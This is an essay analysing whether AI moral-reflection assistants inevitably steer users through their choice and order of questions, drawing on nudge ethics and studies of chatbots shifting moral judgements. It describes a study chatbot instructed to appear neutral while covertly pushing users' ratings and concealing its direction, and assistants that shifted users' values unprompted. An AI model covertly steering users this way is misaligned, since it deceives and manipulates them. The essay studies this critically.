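Grill concedes part of this. A town could design a park purely for beauty and cost. Even if the town foresaw that one design would encourage meditation and another football, Grill expects the critics to have no complaint if those effects played no part in the decision. But Grill denies that intending to influence people is wrong in itself. Someone who puts a warning sign beside a power station intends to change people's behaviour, and so does a park designer who paints the bins yellow to reduce littering. Grill concludes that no artificial choice environment is morally neutral, and that if changing one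 would cost nothing, leaving it as it is needs as much justification as changing it.

Grill allows that untouched wilderness might have a special quality, since it contains nobody's attempt to influence us. A defender of silence might say that the woman's life without the assistant is wilderness in this sense. Her mother's kitchen perhaps comes close, but the supermarket contains many attempts to influence her.

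### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles repair the inevitability argument by considering what the person in charge knows. In their version, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict fairly reliably what her customers will choose under every available layout, including the existing one and a random one. A customer who has read about layouts that promote healthy eating recognises Carolyn's as one and complains of manipulation. Carolyn replies that she had to pick some layout and would have known roughly what customers would choose under any of them.

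Naïve Bill, who has spent a week at Heuristics School, knows one trick and tries it out when he becomes manager of a cafeteria. The customer's complaint is fair against Bill, because if he hadn't used the trick, nobody would have been directing what people ate. Both managers control the layout, but Carolyn also controls its effects on behaviour whatever she does, while Bill controls them only if he uses his trick. Ivanković and Moles therefore claim that people who can reliably predict the effects of the existing arrangement and of its alternatives inevitably take control of those effects. In such cases, they say, it makes little moral difference whether the person picks a modified arrangement or an unmodified one.

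A sequel deals with the difference between acting and allowing. Customers protest, Carolyn loses her job, and a skeleton staff who know nothing about behaviour happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she had. James, an expert like her, then takes over, sees what effect the layout will have, and leaves it as it is. Customers still seem to have the same grounds for complaint against him as against Carolyn. He is responsible for the effect because he knew about it and could have prevented it. Ivanković and Moles do not extend this to all acts and omissions. They leave open whether the difference between acting and allowing disappears in these cases or only becomes too small to matter.

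Ivanković and Moles make a similar claim about effects that are foreseen but not intended. Suppose a manager chooses a layout because it looks attractive, knowing that it will also sell more cake. They argue that when she is reasonably certain of this side effect, it matters much less that she did not intend it. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people tended to judge a foreseen harm as if it were intended. They also quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who wrote that once behavioural science shows how people's choices depend on their setting, "intentionality is forced, in a sense".

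This is the weaker half of the argument. Ivanković and Moles acknowledge that Knobe's subjects did not usually treat foreseen benefits as intended, so the experiments may be better evidence about blame than about intention. A designer's aims also affect what she does later. If she chose the opening question about farms because it puts people off meat, she will replace it when it stops working and look for a stronger one. A designer who chose it because users find it easy to answer will do neither, even if she knows how it affects their diets. Someone who cares what an assistant will be like next year therefore has reason to ask what its designers are trying to achieve. Ivanković and Moles do not claim to have settled the matter, and say that the burden of proof falls on people who think intentions affect what is permissible here.

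The argument about acting and allowing is more persuasive, and it weakens one common defence of silence. If a company's staff know that leaving farms out keeps people eating meat, the company cannot say it merely refrained from influencing those people.

### Looking for a way out

An assistant's designers could still try to avoid the problem by not choosing, or by making sure that nobody knows enough to be responsible. People have mostly suggested these strategies for cafeterias and governments, and they work differently in conversation.

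The simplest way to avoid choosing would be to decline all moral questions. The assistant would then add no selection of its own, and no user could complain that its designers had talked her into anything. But she would still decide under the influence of habit, family and shops, and Ivanković and Moles note that giving up choice architecture can leave people to businesses that exploit their weaknesses for profit. A user might also read a refusal as a sign that eating meat is a matter of taste, or that the subject is too contentious to be worth her time, just as some of the employees Madrian and Shea studied read a default as advice. Someone also has to decide which questions are moral. If the assistant declines "Is it wrong to eat chicken?" but answers "How long should I roast a chicken?", it treats one side's practice as ordinary.

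Answering only what the user asks is more helpful and gives her control of the subject. Sunstein often compares good nudges to a satellite navigation device, which helps people reach a destination they have chosen themselves. The comparison works for a user who has decided to eat less meat and wants to know how to cook lentils. A user who asks whether she should go on eating meat has not chosen a destination, and no answer covers exactly what she asked. The assistant has to choose whether to discuss her health, the animals, the climate, her family or all of them briefly, and how long the answer should be. Even if a user asks something as narrow as whether chicken is healthy, the assistant could discuss only protein, or also the antibiotics some farms use. Answering only what a user asks also favours the considerations she already knows about.

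Choosing the opening question at random would stop designers from favouring one side by always putting its concerns first, but the opening would still influence each user. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, whom Ivanković and Moles quote, says that under a random layout nobody is "under anyone else's control". Yet the result would still depend on which questions the designers put in the pool. Suppose, for illustration, that opening with a question about farms leads 40 in every 100 undecided users to eat less meat, and opening with one about family leads 10 to do so. Choosing between the two at random would bring the figure to 25. If the designers added a second question about animals, with the same effect as the farm question, a random draw from the three would bring it to 30.

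Ivanković and Moles doubt that some things can be randomised at all. They ask what a random park would look like, and how a doctor could randomise the way she presents a diagnosis to a patient who has come to her for help. A conversation is more like that consultation than a cafeteria, because each question has to follow from the last answer. Ivanković and Moles also point out that nobody would accept a truly random layout. In one of their examples, a cafeteria could display food with added iron, which would be good for most customers but very harmful to people with haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body. A manager who rules out the dangerous layouts before choosing one at random has already done some choice architecture, and she then has to explain why she did not rule out the useless ones too. The designers of an assistant would surely make the same kind of judgement,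 since they would not let it open, by chance, with a detailed description of slaughter for a user who had just mentioned an eating disorder.

The assistant could instead list every consideration that bears on eating meat and let the user pick which to discuss. Sunstein concedes to opponents of paternalism that officials can often do something similar, by dropping defaults and relying on people to choose actively. A list would give the user a good deal of control, and she might find something on it she would never have asked about. But no list of what bears on a moral question is complete. The designers would also have to decide whether "animals" was one entry or five, what to call each entry, and which came first. The television channels suggest that entries near the top would get more attention, and if the list were very long, tired users would pick from the first few lines. Some people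 also do not want to choose, and Sunstein thinks it can be paternalistic to make them. The woman asked for help partly because she did not know where to start.

The designers could also remain ignorant of what their choices do. If nobody at the company knew which openings put people off meat, nobody would control the effect in Ivanković and Moles's sense. Ivanković and Moles concede that this is possible in principle and would avoid their argument, but they doubt that it would be practical or desirable. Grill notes that a government could forbid its designers to consider behavioural effects, but would have trouble checking that they obeyed, especially when other criteria left the decision open. A company that kept itself ignorant also could not find out whether its assistant was harming anyone. Its ignorance would change whom users could hold responsible for the assistant's influence, but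 would not reduce that influence.

Ivanković and Moles mention in a footnote that artificial intelligence might eliminate choice architects in the distant future. In one respect it already has, because a language model usually produces its opening question without anyone having written it. But people at the company train the model, write its general instructions and can read its output, so they have the same opportunity as James to notice the layout and leave it or change it.

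Lastly, the assistant could warn the user that it has started with farms, that it could have started with her family, and that the order may affect her view. The law professor Gregory Mitchell argued in 2005 that people can overcome such influences, and that asking them to give reasons for their choices can reduce the effect of wording. Ivanković and Moles reply with the example of Jeff, a high school senior. Carolyn has put up posters warning students about the ways a cafeteria can influence them, and her staff prompt students to think about their reasons. Jeff pays attention for a few days, then becomes preoccupied with his exams and friends and stops noticing the posters. He cannot reflect on every choice environment he enters. An assistant's user may be more attentive than Jeff, since she has come in order to reflect, but she too will stop reading a notice that appears in every reply.

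*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on reasoning and self-control, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge does not depend on whether they are told about it, but does depend on whether they already wanted the option it favours. That offers some protection to a committed vegan or a committed meat-eater, but less to someone who does not yet know what she wants. Giving a warning also means choosing what to mention. If the assistant says that it could have started with her family, it has brought up her family and left out the climate.

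All of these strategies influence the user's choice, so they don't refute the third premise. Several are still useful. Answering what the user asks and offering a list both leave more up to her, while random order prevents systematic bias among the options the designers chose.

### When ignorance stops being an excuse

The designers of today's assistants may not know enough to be in Carolyn's position. Ivanković and Moles treat inevitability as a threshold. Someone who can predict the effects of only some arrangements has not reached it, and can still choose an arrangement whose effects she does not control. They expect people to reach the threshold mainly where there are few options and stable effects, as with cafeterias and defaults, though they say physicians may reach it with their patients. A prison warden with only red and green paint doesn't need much expertise to reach it if he has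 good evidence that red makes prisoners aggressive and green soothes them. But a conversation about meat can go in practically unlimited ways, and no one could predict most of them.

But the designers could learn the effects of a coarser choice than the wording of each sentence, such as whether the assistant should usually begin with the user's circumstances or with the facts about farming. The company could try both openings on its users, in the same randomised comparison that would test the second premise. Until then, someone who had picked the farm opening could honestly say she had no idea what it would do. Afterwards, keeping that opening or replacing it would be a decision with known results. So would going back to picking at random, because the company could work out the average effect of the two openings.

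Carolyn needs only a rough idea of how her customers will choose. She may make mistakes, and she does not have to state her predictions as statistics or know what any particular customer will eat. Ivanković and Moles compare her to casino managers, who can expect gamblers as a group to leave with less money but cannot say who will pull which lever. An assistant might predict better than Carolyn, because the user tells it about herself. If its designer knew that users who mention their parents are especially likely to drop the subject of animals after a question about Sunday lunch, the designer would know much more about this user than Carolyn knows about any one customer.

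Accountability grows with that knowledge. In Ivanković and Moles's view, the manager who displays the iron-rich food knowing whom it will harm is accountable for the harm even though she did not intend it, and she would be equally accountable for a harmful layout that she inherited and left alone. The same would apply to what an assistant leaves out. If testing showed that most users who weren't told about the barns regretted it when they found out, a company could not excuse the omission by saying that nobody had asked.

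Deliberately not testing is a harder case, and the repaired argument does not directly cover it because it applies to people who can already make the prediction. A company that had never thought of the question has a reasonable excuse, but the excuse is much weaker for one that routinely measures whether a change in wording keeps users talking for longer and declines to measure whether it changes their moral views. That company could easily have found out and chose not to. It still bears less responsibility than a company that knew, because it may honestly have expected no effect, though fewer companies will be able to claim that as prediction improves.

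The designers' knowledge also changes what critics can reasonably object to. If Ivanković and Moles are right, a user cannot object to Carolyn's counterpart merely for arranging the conversation with its effects in mind, because she could not have arranged it otherwise. The user can still object to the arrangement she chose. Sunstein draws the same distinction in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), a short statement on Verfassungsblog. He calls it pointless to object to nudging as such, but allows objections to particular nudges and the goals behind them.

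The repaired argument does not settle which arrangement to choose. Ivanković and Moles compare a cafeteria that no expert has modified with one that an expert has rearranged to promote healthy food that students would otherwise overlook. Their argument establishes only that being unmodified does not count in the first one's favour. The expert might still prefer whatever serves the customers by their own standards, whatever costs them least, or a more "natural" ordering, and she may also need reasons that the customers could accept. Thaler and Sunstein, by contrast, moved directly from the inevitability of influence to the advice to promote people's welfare. More research into behaviour will not supply the missing standard either, since a vegan and a cattle farmer could run the same trial of the two openings, agree on every figure, and still choose different openings.

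## How the choice of questions and facts moves people

Suppose that ten considerations bear on whether the woman should go on eating meat, five on each side, and that there is time to discuss only four. Each consideration has a weight from 1 to 5, which is how much it would count with her if she thought it through. Against meat, the crowded barns might weigh 5, slaughter 4, the climate 3, the antibiotics that some farms use 2, and the land that feed crops take up 1. In favour, her mother's roast might weigh 5, the ease of getting enough protein and iron 4, the pleasure of eating meat 3, the trouble of learning new recipes 2, and the price of substitutes 1. Each side adds up to 15, so she would be evenly torn if she heard all ten.

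An assistant can choose four considerations out of ten in 210 ways. Ten of those selections come entirely from one side, and 100 have three from one side and one from the other. A designer who wants balance will keep only the remaining 100, which have two from each side. But those 100 still differ a great deal. If the assistant discusses the barns and slaughter on one side, and recipes and the price of substitutes on the other, the case against meat is ahead by 9 to 3, a net weight of +6. If it discusses antibiotics and land on one side, and the roast and nutrition on the other, the net weight is −6. Only 16 of the 100 are exactly even, and 32 put one side ahead by 3 or more.

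The number of considerations on each side is a poor guide to how far a conversation tilts. The climate, antibiotics and land together weigh 6 and the roast alone weighs 5, so a selection with three points against meat and one in favour can be closer to even than many selections with two of each. If the designer knew the weights, she could allow only the 16 even selections. But the weights vary between users, and each user came partly to find out their own. A vegan would give the barns a far higher weight, and a cattle farmer might give them none.

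Real considerations overlap, and the weight of each depends on its wording and on what came before it. The count is still enough to support the first premise (selection), because an assistant that can't cover everything in the time available has to pick one of many possible conversations. It doesn't settle the second premise (influence), because the woman may think of the other six considerations herself, or she may make the same decision whichever ones the assistant raises.

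### How a question steers without stating a view

An assistant adds content to the conversation when it asks questions, just as it does when it tells her about barns. The content is less visible in questions, and much of the appeal of the Socratic designs is that they seem to add nothing.

Some questions influence a person through what they presuppose. "Which meat would you find easiest to give up?" presupposes that she will give something up, and "How would you replace the protein?" presupposes that she would otherwise not get enough. She can reject the assumption, but only if she notices it, and even then answering is easier than objecting.

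A question can also direct attention while assuming almost nothing. "What do you know about how farms raise the animals you eat?" is an open question, but the person asked will still spend the next few minutes thinking about farms. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) connects this influence to the framing theory of the communication scholar Robert Entman. He held that a message shapes how people interpret a subject through what it asserts, and also through what it makes prominent, which causes it stresses and what moral evaluation it invites.

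The wording of a question also affects whose interests a person considers. "Who would be affected if you stopped eating meat?" brings to mind her mother and perhaps the local butcher, while "Who is affected when you eat it?" brings to mind chickens and perhaps slaughterhouse workers. Even the word "who" in the second question has some influence, because it treats a chicken as somebody.

Questions can also favour one kind of thinking over another. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compares an agent adapted to help people think about large decisions, such as having a child or moving to another country, with an ordinary language-model agent. The ordinary agent pushed all its users towards analytical thinking, whatever their habits. The adapted agent also drew out feelings and intuitions. If the woman's attachment to Sunday lunch is mostly a feeling, an assistant that keeps asking for reasons puts that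 feeling at a disadvantage.

A follow-up, *Why This and Not That?* (2026), calls the agent's switch from one aspect of a decision to another a "silent strategic decision" and tries having the agent make it openly. At each such point, the agent describes a pattern it has noticed in the user's reflections and asks whether she recognises it and how she would like to go on. This gives the user a real say, but the agent still decides which patterns to mention and how to word the options, one of which reads "Explore your feelings, personal values, and emotions".

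### A neutral coach with a direction

Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to sound neutral and avoid taking sides, but they also gave it a list of considerations to raise and a direction to push in. They described it in its instructions as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". The 53 participants, young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, each read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scenario again. In four of the rounds they discussed the scenario with the coach. In the other four, which served as the control, they chatted with a chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

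The coach pushed ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. To push a rating up, it was instructed to emphasise foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties of the person's role, the number of people affected, and neglected alternatives. To push one down, it was instructed to emphasise motives, pressure, missing information, whether the damage could be repaired, and proportionality. It was to do this "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user", and never to reveal its direction. The considerations on both lists seem reasonable, and a fair-minded person would want to hear them all.

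| Average immorality rating (1 to 9) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach pushing towards stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Coach pushing towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversations (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because many participants gave a rating of 5 or higher to every scenario they discussed with the coach. Participants found the coach and the control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that nobody noticed the influence, but the ratings don't establish this, because a person can notice that a chatbot is influencing them and still like it.

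One weakness of the design is that the coach always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by looking separately at the control scenarios that had started above 5. Those ratings did not fall straight after the conversation, so drift cannot explain the immediate effect. They had fallen by the two-week follow-up, however, so drift may explain part of the lasting change towards leniency.

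The control conversations also had nothing to do with the scenarios, and thinking about a nepotistic manager for five minutes might have moved some ratings without a coach. The change can't be attributed to the questions alone, because the coach also offered comparisons and common-sense principles and invited people to adjust their view slightly. On a second measure, how much punishment participants said each person deserved, the coach's overall effect was small at first and undetectable two weeks later.

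Even so, this is close to the second premise in action. When instructed to push, the same chatbot, with the same manner, moved people up or down depending on which of two lists of legitimate considerations it drew from.

### Models with a moral theory

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, holding that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from outcomes, looking for whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people worked through 20 moral dilemmas alone, then in discussion with one of the two models a week later, and alone again two weeks after that.

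Half of the dilemmas described a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and half described a similar act that would not. Someone who refuses both kinds of act is following a rule against harm, and someone who refuses only the second kind is weighing consequences. Comparing the two sets of answers gives each person separate scores for duty-based and outcome-based thinking, so a rise in one does not automatically count as a fall in the other.

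The two groups started almost identical. Straight after the conversations, people who had talked to the duty-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duty-based thinking than the other group, and people who had talked to the outcome-based model scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Even these smaller gaps are large by the standards of the field, and much larger than the effect of a typical nudge. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect may have come from remembering their earlier answers.

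A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that answered the dilemmas without a model. Compared with that group, the duty-based model raised duty-based thinking by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered outcome-based thinking by about as much. The outcome-based model raised outcome-based thinking by 0.67 standard deviations and left duty-based thinking roughly unchanged. Participants then rated eleven policies that their local government might adopt, none of which they had discussed with a model.

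According to Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the rise in duty-based thinking made people less willing to vote for each of the eleven policies and less inclined to agree with ten of them, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies included abortion rights, a near-total ban on private guns, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, so this was not a shift to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of duties worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good, and so prefer the status quo. The outcome-based model did not have this effect on any policy, perhaps because people who agree that consequences matter can still expect very different consequences.

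The policy figures are estimates of how much influence came through the change in moral thinking. They depend on the assumption that nothing else connects a person's moral thinking with her views on policy, and they are less certain than a simple difference between groups. If they hold up, they suggest that steering can change people's views on subjects that never came up. The woman's conversation about chickens might then affect her views on fur or on medical experiments on animals.

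A reflection assistant is not supposed to argue from a single moral theory, so Lyu and colleagues' models are closer to advocates. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested an even clearer case of advocacy. Its 130 participants, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would prevent five. In one version the participant can pull a switch, and in the other they would have to push a man off a footbridge. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing five lines of argument for the answer they had rejected, and judged the case again. About 32% reversed their judgement on the switch and 37% on the footbridge.

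Older participants reversed more often than younger ones, 39% against 23% for the switch and 41% against 32% for the footbridge, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On the footbridge, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to reverse. Tamura and colleagues caution that few of the older group had used a language model before, so novelty may explain some of the age gap. The study also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person.

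They also found that how much people trusted AI in general made no detectable difference to whether they changed their minds. In both cases, people were more likely to reverse their judgement if they had found it difficult, and in the switch case, also if they had little confidence in it. People who bring a moral question to an assistant tend to find it difficult, so users of a reflection assistant are probably easier to sway than the general population.

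### Assistants asked only to help

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examined a case much closer to the one the argument is about. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice to people with real dilemmas, such as someone offered a better-paid job in another city whose partner wants to stay put. Everyone did this three times with different dilemmas, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before writing in the second round, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model was instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend an answer or settle the question, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already present in the dilemma.

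Each conversation began with the same message from the participant, asking what the main things worth weighing were. The model therefore opened by selecting.

Participants who talked to a model moved towards what Rahman and colleagues call personal focus, giving more weight to their own achievement and independence relative to tradition, security and care for others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations compared with participants who read the fixed text. It came mainly from higher scores on items about success and status, while concern for others barely fell. The shift occurred with all three models, and participants' ratings of the assistant did not predict how far they shifted. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

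This is good evidence that an assistant can steer people without being instructed to, but weak evidence about whether it changes their conclusions. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people's advice favoured. When they compared the advice texts, the dilemma accounted for 81% of the variation in a map of the texts' meaning, and which of the three assistants or the fixed text people were given accounted for 0.6%. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may have come from extra time spent thinking. Even so, a shift that lasts only as long as the conversation can matter if the person decides before it ends, as the woman who gave up chicken did.

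They also found that one model's replies to different people were very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between replies averaged 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. An assistant therefore gives much the same selection of questions and facts to users whose thoughts vary widely. A friend who always asked about farms would affect only a few people, and their other friends would ask about other things.

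Other recent experiments are less clear. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with a language model, and every version of the model shifted their opinions compared with a group that had no conversation. Even a non-directive version with no instruction to persuade did so, and it had more effect on people who initially disagreed with it. This is what one would expect if the model's unprompted leanings came through in the conversations.

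*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed or always agreed. Of those who talked to the balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% for the disagreeing one and 33% for the agreeing one. The 31% is high for a balanced chatbot, but every group talked to a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds after discussing the topic with a friend or thinking about it alone.

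*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 336 people discussed American defence spending with one of three chatbots that supplied the same facts. One was instructed to persuade people towards lower spending, one towards higher spending, and the third to ask balanced questions. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 with the first, rose by 0.18 with the second and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Neither the neutral group's change nor its difference from the group whose chatbot argued for cuts was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot show whether the neutral chatbot had no effect or moved people slightly towards cuts.

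Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot whose values clash with their own, but the evidence for it is weak. Twelve of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts ended up wanting to spend more, compared with nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. Most liberals who talked to the chatbot arguing for higher spending did not change their position, and over a third moved in its direction.

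None of these experiments isolates the choice of questions and facts. They all randomised the kind of chatbot people were assigned to, or something like it. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of that assignment from other things a researcher might mean by the effect of a conversation, such as the effect of the opening message or of a single feature like rudeness. A direct test of the second premise would compare groups that differ only in the accurate considerations they hear.

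### What happens in ordinary use

Participants in laboratory studies discuss topics the researcher chooses. *Who's in Charge?* instead covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Language models graded the transcripts so that the researchers did not have to read them. They graded, among other things, "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user lets the AI make moral judgements for her. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

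In the typical case, unlike in the conversations about meat, a user asks whether she was wrong or whether her partner is manipulating her, and the assistant gives a confident verdict on someone's character. Users in these conversations nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely argued with it. They also seem to like such replies. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of approving ratings than usual.

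The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found such signs for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgements, but they do not treat this as good news, because their method can detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognises it and says so before the conversation ends.

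The grading scheme also could not have detected steering by selection, since it would probably have flagged neither conversation about meat. So the low rates suggest that few people openly leave moral judgments to Claude, but they are not evidence either way on whether its choice of perspectives affects people.

### Shouldn't good reasons move people?

Someone could accept all of this and ask what there is to complain about. The woman learned how chickens live, thought about it, and stopped buying chicken. People ought to change their minds when they hear a good reason, and an assistant that left every user exactly as it found her would be of little use. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), groups discussed ethical issues in technology design with AI agents taking part, and their scores for noticing ethical problems and reasoning about consequences rose by well over one standard deviation.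 Most people would call that education. (The scores compare the same people before and after, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.)

*Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment in a way that supports the objection. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI disempowers her if it leads her to believe that the forest is scrubland or pressures her into a ranking of values that is not hers, but not merely by changing what she does. By that definition, telling the woman a true fact about barns can only help her.

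The objection is right that being moved is not in itself an injury, and the second premise is consistent with that. But there are good reasons on both sides of the question about meat, and the assistant's selection determines which of them she hears. The woman who kept the Sunday roast also responded to good reasons. The two groups in Lyu and colleagues' study started out alike and discussed the same dilemmas with models that reasoned from serious moral theories, yet they moved apart. Both groups may have learned something, but they cannot both have been moving towards the whole truth about those dilemmas.

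A defender of the assistant could answer that the woman will hear four considerations in one conversation and the other six elsewhere, and will end up with the view she would have reached anyway. If so, the second premise would hold only until her views settled. The evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found was gone within the hour, while those found by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues were still present after two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues' had shrunk somewhat. Meat may be a favourable case for the defender, because the woman will eat several times a day in the company of people with opinions about it. Few people are reminded in daily life of the man on the footbridge, or of the other side of a private question they have discussed only with an assistant.

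## The order of questions and the moment to stop

Even if the woman hears the other six considerations elsewhere, as the defender of the assistant expects, she will hear all ten in some order. If that order can change her conclusion, the assistant's opening question can affect more than how soon she reaches it, and two people who hear the same considerations can end up disagreeing. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether order matters by giving two groups of people the same moral cases in opposite orders.

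### Trolley cases in two orders

In 2008, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello asked people about both versions of the trolley problem, the switch and the footbridge. Pulling the switch was acceptable to 94% of those who considered it first, compared with 78% of those who considered the footbridge first. Just under half accepted pushing the man, whichever case came first.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed in this and earlier experiments that an action people normally accept loses support when it comes right after one they condemn. An action they normally condemn gains no support by coming after one they accept. In their experiment, people judged five trolley cases, starting with either the mildest or the harshest. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that 32% said the character should not pull the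 switch when that case came first, and 68% said so when it came last. For the footbridge, the figures were 76% and 80%. Only 25 people judged the cases in each order, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The pattern matters for the conversation about farms, in which the assistant asked how the woman would feel about a dog kept in a crowded barn. Most people would condemn that and see nothing wrong with buying bacon. If moral judgements about animals behave like judgements about trolleys, asking about the dog first should make her harsher about bacon, while asking about bacon first should not change her opinion of the barn. Wiegmann and colleagues also expected a judgement to carry over more readily between similar cases. A questioner who moved from the dog to a pig and then to a chicken might therefore shift her judgement more than one who went straight from the dog to the chicken.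 Nobody seems to have tried this with animals, but good Socratic questioners move by small steps.

### Philosophers, delay and expertise

The order of questions may sway only people who have never thought about trolley problems before. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the "expertise defence", which holds that experiments on laypeople are no guide to the judgements of trained philosophers.

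*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. When the footbridge case came first, 73% of the philosophers rated pushing the man and pulling the switch as equally good or bad, compared with 54% when the switch case came first. The gap was about the same for the other academics (71% and 55%) and for everyone else (68% and 53%). Order also affected how people judged harming someone as opposed to failing to help.

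The philosophers then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Of those who had seen the switch case first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the footbridge case first. Some had apparently chosen a principle to fit judgements that the order of the cases had produced.

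Three years later, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch case and one harsher case, either the footbridge or a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor.

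| Average rating (1 = extremely good, 7 = extremely bad) | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping a man through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of pulling the switch went from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the harsher cases also shifted a little, so the one-way pattern is only a tendency.

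The philosophers were about as sensitive to order as everyone else. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, and fewer of them rated the two cases alike (39%, against 54% of the other participants). But the gap between the two orders was no smaller. Nor was it smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or among those who claimed expertise in it. Among the 99 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. That gap was wider than among the other philosophers, but with so few specialists the difference could be chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised. They still expected some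 level of expertise to protect people from order effects, but had found no evidence of one.

The effect on principles did not appear when the study was repeated. 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch case first, and 62% after seeing it second. Among the other academics, order had a small effect opposite to the one predicted. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of 2012, too few for a proper comparison.

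This failure is important because of when people gave their answers. They rated the first case before seeing the second, so a person who then changed her mind could not revise her first rating. Her second rating might also reflect something she had learned from the first case, although a professional ethicist is unlikely to learn much from it in under a minute. The question about the doctrine came at the end, when everybody had seen the same cases. The experiments are good evidence that order affects the judgements people make along the way, but much weaker evidence that it affects what they believe once they have heard everything. If an assistant's user acts on her conclusion that evening, the judgements along the way may matter most.

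### How many judgements move

Demaree-Cotton accepts that these effects exist but argues that they leave most judgements unchanged. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, people read about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. Of those who read first about him lying to a stranger and later about him lying to a friend, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend. Of those who read the cases in the opposite order, 66% did. The 22-point difference suggests that about 22 people in 100 would have answered differently in the other order, while about 78 would have given the same answer.

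Demaree-Cotton did the same for every suitable experiment on order or wording and found that, on average, 80% of people would have given the same judgement either way. That seems reliable enough for most purposes, just as most people consider their eyesight reliable although it sometimes misleads them. Demaree-Cotton adds that research outside ethics has found weaker effects where people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. Trolley cases are strange, remote and hard to decide, so order should have less influence on whether people think torture is wrong.

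But 80% is probably too high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that comparing two groups does not accurately measure how many individuals would change their answers. Suppose that reversing the order would change 30 people in 100 from yes to no and 10 from no to yes. The groups would differ by only 20 points, although the order had decided 40 people's answers. The difference between the groups is therefore the smallest share of people whom the order could have affected. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, separately points out that even people who keep the same opinion may hold it more or less strongly depending on the order. The woman might decide to give up chicken in either order, but keep to the decision for a year after one and a week after the other.

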